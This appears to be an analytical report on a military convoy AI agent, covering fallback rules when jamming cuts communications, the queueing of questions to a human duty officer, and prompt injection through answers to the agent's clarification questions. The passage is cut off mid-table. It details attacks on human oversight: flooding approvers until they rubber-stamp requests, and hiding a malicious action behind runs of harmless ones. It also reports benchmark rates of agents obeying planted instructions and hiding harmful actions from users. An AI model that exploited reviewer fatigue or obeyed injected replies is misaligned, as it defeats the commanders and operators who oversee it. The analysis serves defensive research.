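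Only part of this evidence applies to the convoy agent. The agent needs just a few short messages, usually farther back from the front, while an FPV pilot needs continuous video right at the front, where the jammers are. Losses in Ukraine therefore probably overstate how easily an enemy could cut the agent off. Trucks can't trail a fiber for 50 km, but the brigade could run cables from its headquarters to relay stations near the road, which would leave a shorter radio hop to jam. The evidence for autonomy is also narrower than it looks, because steering for the last few hundred meters toward a target that a person has chosen is a very different job from deciding what a commander meant by "secure".

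### What the US directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The version in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the possible causes of failure but has no rule specifically about lost communications. It requires weapons to complete an engagement within limits of time and place that match what their commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from its operator. If the enemy has jammed the link, it can only end the engagement. But a weapon that is still within its limits may carry on without a link.

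The earlier version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was more explicit about semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It required designers to make sure that such a weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and attack new targets by itself after losing communications. The sentence containing this requirement is missing from the 2023 text.

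Its removal probably changed less than one might think. Under the 2023 definitions, a weapon designed to pick new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, with exceptions mostly for defensive systems that an operator supervises. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on geographic area is new, and concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and space. He also points out that the testing requirement is softer, since tests must now "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons behave as intended, where the old text said "ensure".

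The 2023 version of the directive may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule, and dates the memorandum to June 5. The deadline was therefore September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

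The 2023 directive does not cover unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to the convoy agent or its drones. It also seems not to cover Army Cyber Command's planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents, which are to work inside an adversary's computers. Whoever builds or commands systems like these chooses the fallback rule.

### Why a known fallback rule helps the enemy

Suppose the convoy agent has a sound order to cross the bridge and then loses contact. The enemy may have jammed the link just to stop the agent from carrying out the order. Or it may have changed the situation first, for instance by mining the far bank, and then jammed the link so that nobody could warn the agent. The agent can't tell which has happened. The losses below are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

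| Fallback rule | Loss if the enemy jams to stop a sound order | Loss if the enemy changes the situation and then jams | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always halt | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Always continue | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Halt at random, 9 times in 14 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Keep moving but do nothing irreversible | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If the enemy knows that the agent always halts, it will jam the link when the orders are sound and inflict a loss of 6 every time. If it knows that the agent always continues, it will mine the bank before jamming the link and inflict a loss of 10. It could learn which rule the agent follows by watching what the convoys do in a few outages.

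If the agent decides at random whether to halt, the enemy can't dictate its choice by jamming the link. When the agent halts with probability h, the expected loss against an enemy that only wants to stop the order is 6h + (1 − h), or 1 + 5h. Against an enemy that has changed the situation, it is h + 10(1 − h), or 10 − 9h. Raising h increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the worst case is lowest where they are equal. That happens at h = 9/14, where both are about 4.2, and even an enemy that knows these odds can't push the expected loss any higher.

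People will object to an agent that chooses its actions at random. Neighboring units need to know whether ten trucks are about to appear on their road. Testers can't easily certify behavior that varies by design, and the Department of Defense requires weapon interfaces to show operators clearly which actions the system will perform. If drivers die on the far bank, their families will want to know who decided to send them across, and they are unlikely to be satisfied to hear that the choice was random.

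A named officer could meet part of this objection by setting the odds and making the draws before the operation, one for each possible outage, and sharing the list with the staff who need it. Those staff could then predict what the agent would do while the enemy could not, and there would be a record of who approved it. But the list would be another secret to protect. If a draw led to deaths, the officer would also have to defend a policy that was right on average, which is harder than defending a fixed rule that everybody understood. And an average loss of 4.2 is of little use to a brigade that faces this choice only once.

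A graded fallback avoids most of the difficulty. The agent keeps doing whatever it can undo, such as driving toward the river, and puts off the crossing. With losses of 3 and 2, its worst case is better than that of the random rule, and it is completely predictable. Continuing at random one time in ten would make the expected loss 2.8 in both cases, improving the worst case by 0.2. That gain hardly seems worth having an agent that occasionally drives onto a mined bank.

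The graded rule works only until the trucks reach the last point before the river. If the link is still down then, the agent must again choose between halting and continuing. But the enemy has had to keep jamming all that time, which gives the brigade longer to find and destroy the jammer, and the trucks may drive out of its range. The rule works badly if the convoy always waits in the same place, because the enemy can aim its guns there in advance.

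The table also assumes that every outage is hostile. Suppose nine outages in ten come from hills and broken equipment, and the agent loses as much by halting or continuing during those as it would under the first kind of jamming. An agent that always continues then loses at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 on average, while the graded fallback loses about 3. With these numbers, continuing has the lower worst-case average once more than about 78% of outages are not hostile. A unit could reasonably let its agent continue during an exercise, but that might be a serious mistake at war. To choose well, the unit has to know how often its links fail when nobody is attacking them.

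### The dispute over autonomy under jamming

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, makes the best-known case for more autonomy. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he argues that US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that electronic warfare has already disrupted remotely piloted systems in Ukraine. A weapon that needs constant contact could be useless in the Indo-Pacific. With an autonomous weapon, people still exercise judgment, but earlier, when a commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the weapon.

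Horowitz's main example is a future air-to-air missile that finds its target with a computer-vision program. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but that is also true of guided missiles that air forces have used for decades. The Phalanx gun, which has defended US Navy ships since 1980, has an automatic mode for attacks too large for a person to track, and an operator decides when to switch it on. On Horowitz's view, requiring a live link would hold new weapons to a standard that many accepted weapons have never met.

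Horowitz also disputes that US policy requires a "human in the loop". Horowitz is right that the phrase does not appear in the directive, which asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Defense Department official said a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive when using autonomous capabilities. The official may have meant that a person is always responsible, which Horowitz accepts, but a reader could easily take the statement as a promise that somebody can step in.

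Supporters of a human link argue from the ways autonomous weapons can fail. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, cites the directive's own list of causes, including jamming, spoofing, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations. It finds that the 2023 revision left many of the earlier policy's weaknesses in place. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, argues that the preference for human supervision is "more than a normative one".

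The practical argument is strongest when the items on that list occur together. An enemy that can jam the link can often plant decoys too. If a system gains freedom of action whenever its link fails, the enemy can choose when that happens, possibly just after using decoys to change what the system observes. In the fallback game, this is the case in which continuing loses 10.

It is also hard to test how a system would behave at such a moment. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had warned there was no way to assess how vulnerable deployed military AI systems were to attack. DARPA was starting a project called SABER to develop such assessments, using electronic warfare among other techniques. Without these assessments, a commander who approves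 a mission in advance has little idea how the system will cope with an enemy trying to fool it.

The dispute has drawn in the companies that supply the models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026. The June memorandum then stated that no company or adversary should be able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. Read literally, that counts against an agent that halts whenever an enemy jams it. But the White House also wants these systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor them and take corrective action, and both are difficult without a link.

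Much of the disagreement depends on how long an earlier human decision remains sound. A missile reaches its target within minutes of launch, and there is little in the sky around it that it could mistake for an enemy bomber. A convoy drives for hours, among civilians, toward a bridge that the enemy can mine while the trucks are on the road. As a rule of thumb, Horowitz considers autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and he expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight. By that standard, the convoy agent is a poor candidate for acting alone, even though it carries no weapons.

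A commander can prepare for a lost link by answering the agent's likely questions in advance. For example, an order might allow a convoy to cross a river without further contact until 15:00, if its drone sees the engineers' marker on the near bank and no fresh digging on the far bank. The enemy would then have to forge a marker or hide its mines, as well as jam the radio. After 15:00, or if either condition fails, the trucks would stay on their own side of the river and keep trying to reach the duty officer.

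## Flooding the people who answer

Even when the communications link works perfectly, an answer can come too late because the duty officer is busy with other questions. An enemy can cause this delay by staging ambiguous situations faster than the officer can resolve them. The officer can't filter out the extra questions as forgeries, because the brigade's own agent sends them through the proper channel about things it has really seen.

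The enemy can gain from a flood of questions in two ways. If the officer keeps reading every question carefully, urgent ones wait in a backlog. If the officer hurries, they say "yes" to some requests that a careful reader would have refused. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, argue that human oversight gives attackers a new target, and they list fatigue among the things that can take away overseers' control over their own actions.

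### One officer's queue

Suppose the duty officer can handle 20 questions an hour, or one every three minutes on average. The standard formula for a queue with one server gives the average time from question to answer as

1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of questions the officer can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. At 12 questions an hour, the average is 1/8 of an hour, or 7.5 minutes, including the three minutes the officer spends on the question. The formula assumes that questions arrive independently of one another, and that most take less than three minutes while a few take much longer.

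| Questions per hour | Share of the officer's time taken up | Average time to an answer | Answers that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 7.5 minutes | 2% |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 14% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 61% |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, in the end |

Each added question lengthens the wait more when the duty officer is already busy. Going from 12 to 16 questions an hour adds 7.5 minutes to the average wait, while going from 16 to 19 adds 45. If a brigade keeps its duty officer 90% busy on an ordinary day, an enemy therefore needs to add only a few questions to cause long delays.

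These are long-run averages, and the queue builds up slowly near the limit. At 19 questions an hour, the average wait would take days to reach an hour, so an enemy in a hurry would do better to send a burst. If 24 extra questions arrive at once, the officer needs 72 minutes to answer them. Ordinary questions keep arriving at 12 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by only eight an hour and lasts about three hours.

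Taking urgent questions first gets them answered much faster. If four questions an hour are urgent and the officer drops everything else for them, they wait only for each other. They then take an average of 1/(20 − 4) of an hour, or 3.75 minutes, however many other questions are waiting. If the officer finishes the current question first, the average can rise to 6.75 minutes, which is still tolerable. The other questions take longer, averaging 75 minutes instead of 60 when 19 questions arrive per hour in total.

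This works only if the enemy can't make its own questions count as urgent. If it can add 15 staged urgent questions an hour to the four real ones, the urgent queue gets 19 an hour and the average is back to 60 minutes.

### An accidental flood in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and accidentally caused a similar flood of requests to the remote workers who help Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes ask a worker to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the late answers added to the traffic jams.

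In March 2026, The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reported on a city hearing about the outage. Just over 800 of the taxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and stopped 1,593 times, so some stopped more than once. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). City staff called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stalled taxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

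The main lesson for the brigade is that one event can make many agents ask questions at once. The queue formula assumes that questions arrive independently, so it underestimates these floods. Waymo said that its confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. A brigade could easily make the same mistake if it tests a cautious agent with three convoys and expects it to work as well with many more.

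The outage is good evidence only that a flood of requests causes delay. There are no reports that the remote workers began approving requests without reading them, and nobody was trying to time the outage to do harm.

### How many agents one person can answer for

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. A backlog formed during the blackout, even though 70 assistants attending only to the cars that entered the affected area would have had about 11 each. A ratio that works on a quiet day is therefore a poor guide to how many vehicles staff can handle when every vehicle has the same problem.

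Judging a ratio of vehicles to operators requires knowing how often each vehicle asks for help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that seven driverless-vehicle companies, including Waymo and Tesla, all refused to disclose this. If each of the brigade's agents asks two questions an hour, an officer who can answer 20 an hour can support ten agents. An enemy that makes each agent ask four an hour cuts that number to five.

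The duty officer can probably answer fewer questions well than they can answer at all. In a 2007 study by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. They performed clearly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to suffer once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. The duty officer would reach that level at 14 questions an hour, only two more than on an ordinary day. Redirecting missiles is a different job from interpreting an order, so the exact figure may not apply.

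### What heavy load does to people

The queue formula also holds the officer's speed constant however many questions are waiting. Experiments on industrial alarms suggest that people slow down as the load rises. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two that Louisiana State University ran for an industry group. In the first, students handled between 1 and 20 alarms in ten minutes on a pipeline simulator, and their responses slowed only at 20. In the second, working refinery and pipeline operators faced 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms every ten minutes for an hour. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest.

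At 30 alarms every ten minutes, a new one arrived every 20 seconds, so operators who needed 26 seconds for each fell behind. They still handled high- and medium-priority alarms about as quickly as before by spending less time on low-priority ones.

If the duty officer slowed down in the same proportion, each question would take about 4.1 minutes instead of three, and the officer could handle fewer than 15 an hour instead of 20. A flood would then add questions while reducing the number the officer could answer. The comparison is rough, since acknowledging an alarm on a simulator takes less thought than deciding whether a bridge is secure. But the duty officer also has other work to do, which the operators did not have during the test.

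It is less clear how much it matters that most of the messages are unimportant. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, 45 people sorted alarm messages that arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and did a second task when they had time. They had to find the important messages, which made up 2, 6 or 10% of the total. They detected fewer of these when messages arrived every second, but the share of important messages made no measurable difference. With only five people in each combination of speed and share, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The participants were also new to the task, so no long run of false alarms had taught them to stop looking.

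People who guard computer networks have handled long runs of alerts with few successful attacks among them. Yang, Iyer and Wang studied one security operations center, where analysts watch an organization's network for intruders, and counted 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. They had records of attacks for only part of that period, during which 11 attacks succeeded. Most centers get far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organization at roughly 100 a day and the largest at close to 1,000, though other published figures run to well over 10,000.

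The usual result is alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because so many have been harmless. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, consider a submarine sailor who watches the boat's cybersecurity display on top of other duties. Some alerts need a repair that only a depot can make, and others are produced by the system as installed and never clear. The sailor comes to believe that certain types are nearly always harmless and closes them without looking. Conklin and colleagues call that belief rational, given the history, but catastrophic when a real alert arrives.

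An enemy could teach the duty officer the same habit without creating a long queue. Suppose it stages two harmless alarms a day at the bridge for a fortnight. By the end, the officer has looked into 28 reports of digging on the approach road, found nothing each time, and may give the 29th only a glance.

### Approving without reading

An officer who skims can handle far more questions. If each question takes one minute instead of three, μ rises to 60 an hour, and with 19 questions arriving an hour, the average time to an answer falls from an hour to about a minute and a half. A brigade that judges its staff by response times would rate this officer highly.

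Witnesses raised a similar concern about targeting at a September 16, 2026, hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. They said AI can shape the decisions that lead to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the final decision (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. Mysyshyn doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm, and said AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

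This was testimony rather than measurement, and it concerned systems that recommend targets, not agents that ask what an order means. But in both cases the person responding may lack the time or information to decide well, and an enemy that can add to the workload can leave them with less of each.

If tired people approve too much, asking them more often could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026) examined this idea in *Oversight Has a Capacity* using 125 actions that an AI coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or changing a live website. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model or a set of fixed rules scored each action's risk, and the software sent every action above a chosen score to a reviewer and let the rest through.

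The reviewer was a formula that caught every dangerous action until it had done a set number of reviews, called its capacity. Each further review lowered its chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, it reached the floor after 65 reviews.

| Reviews before the simulated reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
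|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring between 64% and 72% of the actions was therefore safer than referring all of them. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. With a reviewer who never tired, referring everything would have been safest. The simulation also leaves out the recovery a duty officer gets from going off shift and sleeping.

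The percentages should not guide anyone's settings, because Turan chose difficult actions. Two thirds of them needed approval or blocking, which is close to the share that was safest to refer. In a brigade where one question in fifty matters, the best share to refer could be much lower. Even at the best setting, 22 to 56% of the dangerous actions got through in the simulation, mainly because the risk scores were poor.

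Turan also simulated a flood, in which an attacker hides one malicious action behind a run of harmless ones. When the software referred 88% of the harmless actions, a run of 50 gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it referred 26%, the attack had no success until the run reached about 100, though by 250 the chance had still risen to the maximum of 80%. Referring fewer harmless actions therefore only delayed the attack's success. But the simulation seems to assume that the software always refers the malicious action, whereas a real agent that asks less often will sometimes fail to do so.

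### Defenses, and how an enemy can use them

Limiting how many questions can reach the officer may not be enough to stop a flood. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that floods of approval requests often succeeded even against a design that limited them within a run. The common agent software they could measure had no such limits.

A cap on questions can also help the enemy. Suppose the brigade limits the officer to 15 questions an hour and the agent drops the rest. On an ordinary day, all 12 get through. If the enemy provokes 48 more an hour, the total rises to 60, and without any ranking only one genuine question in four reaches the officer. Three of the four urgent questions each hour go unanswered, and for those the agent falls back on its rule for missing answers. The effect is the same as jamming but harder to notice, because the radio still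 works and the officer sees a steady 15 questions an hour.

Separate limits for each place would keep alarms at one bridge from crowding out questions about another. But an enemy interested in a particular bridge could use up that bridge's limit with harmless activity and then lay mines there. A better rule would combine questions over the limit into a single message instead of blocking them. The officer might see that 14 more questions about the northern bridge are waiting, with the most serious one on top. Someone should then take a second look at the bridge, as with any run of similar doubts.

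The same problem arises when the limit depends on how busy people are. Conklin and colleagues propose that software on a submarine should estimate the crew's workload from the boat's own instruments, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby, and show fewer low-value alerts when the load is high. They leave some signals that an adversary might influence, including alert volume, out of the estimate. If the convoy agent asked less whenever many questions were waiting, an enemy could quiet it by triggering a flood of them. Conklin and colleagues would also record every alert the software handles alone and have people review a sample. Nobody has yet tested their design on a crew.

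Merging duplicate questions is safer because it loses less. If six agents ask about the same bridge, the officer needs to answer only once, and in San Francisco a single cause left thousands of junctions dark. The risk is that one answer then settles many cases. An enemy could dig up five harmless patches of ground and mine a sixth, hoping the agent merges them and the officer approves them all after checking one. So the agent can safely merge questions when the answer is "wait", but a "go" should apply only to the places someone has checked. The enemy can also vary its alarms so that they don't look like duplicates, though that takes more work.

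Armed forces have long ranked their messages. The United States and its allies mark each one routine, priority, immediate or flash, and handle the higher ranks first. This is the rule that held urgent questions to 3.75 minutes, and the alarm experiments give it some support. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* reports that students performed about 40% better at the higher alarm rate when the screen grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them by time. The professionals gained less, possibly because only 5% of their alarms were high priority.

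The agent sends the questions, so it would normally choose their rank. If it ranks them by what its drone sees, the enemy can raise the rank of the alarms it stages by making them look dramatic. The brigade can make this harder by basing the rank on things it controls, such as what the trucks carry and when the cargo has to arrive. A question about ammunition due before dusk would then outrank one about an empty truck, whatever the drone picture showed. The enemy can still stage alarms along the ammunition convoy's route, but it first has to find out which convoy that is, and it can't easily stage 15 an hour there without someone noticing.

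Another AI system could sort the questions before a person sees them. Suppose it passes on 95% of the urgent ones and 5% of the others. In a flood of 100 questions an hour, four of them urgent, the officer would get about nine, and the average wait for an answer would be just over five minutes. More than half of the nine would still not be urgent. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes this as a basic obstacle in network security, where even very accurate sorting produces many false alarms if real attacks are rare. At 400 questions an hour, with still only four urgent, about 24 would get through and the officer would fall behind again.

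The sorter also discards one urgent question in 20, or about one every five hours if four urgent questions arrive each hour. An enemy that can plant text in what the agent reads may be able to raise that share. Fewer messages also don't always make the work easier. Stanton and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a control room's software removed 80% of the alarms, and the operators then took more actions and more time to bring the plant under control. The removed alarms may have helped them follow events, so the duty officer should be able to look through the questions the sorter held back.

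Extra staff are expensive but hard for an enemy to exploit. If two officers share the queue, the average time to an answer at 19 questions an hour falls from 60 minutes to just under four, and the enemy has to push the total to 39 questions an hour to bring the average back to 60 minutes. A drone operator who stages an alarm every ten minutes causes six questions an hour, so the enemy needs three or four more operators to cancel out each additional officer. This favors the brigade unless each alarm prompts questions from several agents at once or the enemy finds a cheaper method, such as spreading false reports.

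The second officer could instead be reserved for urgent questions. These would then take 3.75 minutes without interrupting anybody, but with only four an hour, the officer would be idle 80% of the time, and a headquarters at war would soon assign them other work. Having both officers share one queue, with urgent questions first, makes better use of their time.

A brigade that can't spare a second officer all day can train people from other desks to step in. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the San Francisco hearing, asked Waymo for something similar, a workforce that could grow quickly in an emergency. The reserves have to be close by, because a burst may do its damage within an hour, and they need practice under a heavy load. In the alarm experiments, professionals and students did about equally well at ten alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast.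 A reserve officer could therefore seem capable in a quiet exercise but be half as fast as the regular officer in a flood.

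## False answers and how language models treat them

An enemy that can forge the answer to an agent's question, or insert something into a genuine answer, doesn't need to wear down a duty officer until they approve a bad request. If the enemy also created the doubt that made the agent ask, it knows roughly what the agent asked and when an answer is due.

### Who sends a false answer, and what it contains

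The simpler kind of false answer comes from an impostor. The agent asks whether a bridge is secure, and someone posing as the duty officer says it is, much as armies have imitated each other's officers by radio. In the other kind, the real duty officer unknowingly passes on something the enemy planted. For example, the officer might look up the bridge in a shared log, find an entry that appears to come from the engineers, and paste it into the reply. If the entry includes an instruction for the agent, such as a change of route, that instruction arrives from the officer's own account. Checking the sender exposes the impostor but not the planted entry, because the officer did send the message.

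*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes three routes for hostile text, ordered from the least access an attacker needs to the most. The attacker can alter a document, calendar or email that an honest person consults before answering. The attacker can also post in a shared channel, such as a group chat, where the agent accepts a reply from any member. The third route is to tamper with the software that assembles the reply before it reaches the agent. An enemy that can only spread false reports might get one into the shared log. Posting in the brigade's chat takes a stolen account or device, and tampering with the software usually takes a break-in.

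False answers also differ in content. A bare "yes, go" contains nothing suspicious, so it would probably fool almost any agent that trusts the sender. Other false answers supply the missing information correctly but add an instruction, such as to send the convoy's schedule to a new address. Research on language models mostly concerns these added instructions, because a model could in principle recognize that they don't belong.

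### Why a model can take a reply as an order

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stretch of text, whereas an ordinary program keeps them separate. That text includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the model's tools fetch, and the model has to work out from labels and context which parts to obey. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls an attack that exploits this in an agent "agent hijacking".

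Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank their sources. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives the usual order: the system's instructions come first, then the user's, then anything in third-party content. Under that ranking, a sentence in a drone report should have no authority over the convoy agent. But the answer to a clarification request seems to come from the user. Sehwag and colleagues point out that the agent has also requested the answer and expects it to contain information the task requires.

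An agent can't avoid the problem by ignoring every instruction in what it reads, because a lot of legitimate work requires following them. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that tells its visitor to enter a code from an email. The convoy agent is even less able to ignore instructions, because it asked the duty officer for one.

*TrustMI* (2026) suggests that a model's response to false messages depends partly on its general level of trust. The paper used pairs of trusting and distrustful responses to learn how to raise or lower that level by adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs. In one example, Qwen3.5-27B was adding up a user's spending when it came across a planted message, supposedly from the user, that asked for a money transfer. With trust turned down, the model refused the transfer and still finished the sum. One example is little evidence of how often this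 works. A convoy agent made more suspicious in this way would also have to keep accepting the duty officer's real answers.

Planted instructions succeed fairly often even in ordinary material. In *INFUSE* (2026), an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded across models by one measure and 15.4% by another. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) covers attacks that tamper with the task itself, which is closer to what a false answer does to an order. These attacks succeeded 11.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.2% against DeepSeek V3.1. A defense added to the prompt lowered those rates only to 8.1% and 22.1%.

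*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with human attackers. According to Gray Swan, the security company that ran it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from its user, so this rate is hard to compare with the other figures.

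### The ASPI experiment

In May 2026, Sehwag and colleagues, most of them connected with the company Scale AI, tested what happens when hostile text arrives as the answer to an agent's question, which the results above do not show. Their test set, ASPI (Ambiguous-State Prompt Injection), has 728 scenarios, each of which pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. Of these, 407 are set in a simulated workplace with email, calendar and files, 130 in banking, 97 in a messaging service and 94 in travel booking.

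They deleted one necessary detail from each task. For instance, a request to update "my rent payment" became a request to update "my payment". The agent could not recover the missing detail with its tools, so it had to ask. A second language model played the user and answered the agent's questions. In the hostile runs, its reply contained both the missing detail and the attacker's goal.

For comparison, the same agent also did each task with complete instructions, and the attacker's goal was hidden in data that its tools fetched. The task, the goal and the simulated software were the same in both versions, so each scenario served as its own control. Fixed rules determined whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal, and the attack success rate is the share of cases in which it had.

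The agent could ask its question through a software tool and receive the hostile reply as the tool's output, or the reply could appear in the conversation as a message from the user.

| Model | In fetched data, complete task | In fetched data, after a question | In the reply, through the question tool | As a user message, complete task | As a user message, after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
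| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 75.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.9% | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 66.3% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 3.7% | 24.3% | 74.7% | 82.8% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 34.0% | 33.5% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 7.4% | 35.7% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 14.5% | 42.2% | 29.8% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 12.2% | 63.1% | 68.3% | 90.6% |
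| Qwen3-235B | 41.9% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 47.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 50.9% | 77.3% | 65.5% | 78.2% |

The main comparison is between attacks placed in fetched data during a complete task and attacks placed in a reply through the question tool. For OpenAI's o3, attack success rose from 1.8% with fetched data to 34.0% with a reply. The increase was similar for Gemini 3 Flash and larger for Kimi K2.5.

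The figures for complete tasks cover all 728 scenarios, while the others cover only those in which the model asked a question, which were 54% to 81% of the total depending on the model. Because the models asked in different scenarios, some might have faced easier attacks than others. Sehwag and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparison on the 68 scenarios in which all ten models asked, and the ranking hardly changed.

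### Being in doubt, or trusting the reply

A model might obey more hostile instructions after asking a question because being in doubt makes it less careful about everything it reads. Or it might trust the reply in particular. Sehwag and colleagues separated these effects by also hiding the attack in fetched data after the agent had asked its question. The total change is then the sum of two differences:

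(fetched data after a question − fetched data in a complete task) + (reply − fetched data after a question)

In the scenarios where Gemini 3 Flash asked a question, attacks in fetched data succeeded 2.4% of the time when the model had complete instructions and 7.4% after it asked a question. Attacks in the reply succeeded 35.7% of the time. Being in doubt therefore added 5 percentage points, and putting the attack in the reply instead of fetched data added about 28. For Kimi K2.5, being in doubt lowered attack success by 4.6 points, while putting the attack in the reply raised it by about 51.

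Across the ten models, the effect of being in doubt ranged from −16 to +5 points, while the answer channel added more than 20 points for seven of them. An agent with an open question does not seem to become much more gullible about what its drones and reports show, so the enemy has to get its text into the answer. This is fairly good news for a brigade whose enemy can only plant things near the bridge.

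The channel effect may be somewhat overstated, because the attack was probably better disguised in the user's replies than in the fetched data. The attacker's goal was the same in every condition, but the simulated user wrote each hostile reply to fit the agent's question. A real enemy would also try to make its text fit, so this difference matters more for explaining the result than for judging the brigade's risk.

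### The conflicting claims about Claude Opus 4.7

Sehwag and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.7 in one passage as robust both in ordinary work and after it asks a question, but in another they say that it degrades after it asks a question. Scale AI's own summary, *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* (Siegel, 2026), calls it the only model that was robust in both settings.

The figures support the first claim for replies that come through the question tool. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time in ordinary work and 2.2% of the time in the reply. In the scenarios where the model asked, the success rate was 0.9 points lower in the reply, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.125). All the successes came from the travel tasks.

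Claude Opus 4.7 resisted hostile text that a tool returned, but when the same attacker's goal came in a user message, the model carried it out 58.3% of the time. That rate is below the 75.7% for user messages in complete tasks, so asking a question didn't make the model more vulnerable here either.

This is hard to call simply a fault, since models are supposed to do what their users say. For the brigade, the same model could be very safe or very unsafe depending on how the software delivers the duty officer's answer. Returning answers through a tool helped in nearly every model, though the difference for DeepSeek V3.2 was less than a point.

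### What two defenses left over

Sehwag and colleagues tried two defenses on the Gemini models. A prompt guard scans each incoming message, replaces any passage that looks like an attack, and leaves the rest so that the agent still gets its answer. Before the agent continues, a tool filter removes the tools that the task doesn't seem to need, but keeps the question tool.

| Model and defense | Attack success in the reply | Attack success as a user message | Tasks completed after an honest reply |
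|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 35.7% | 85.5% | 55.2% |
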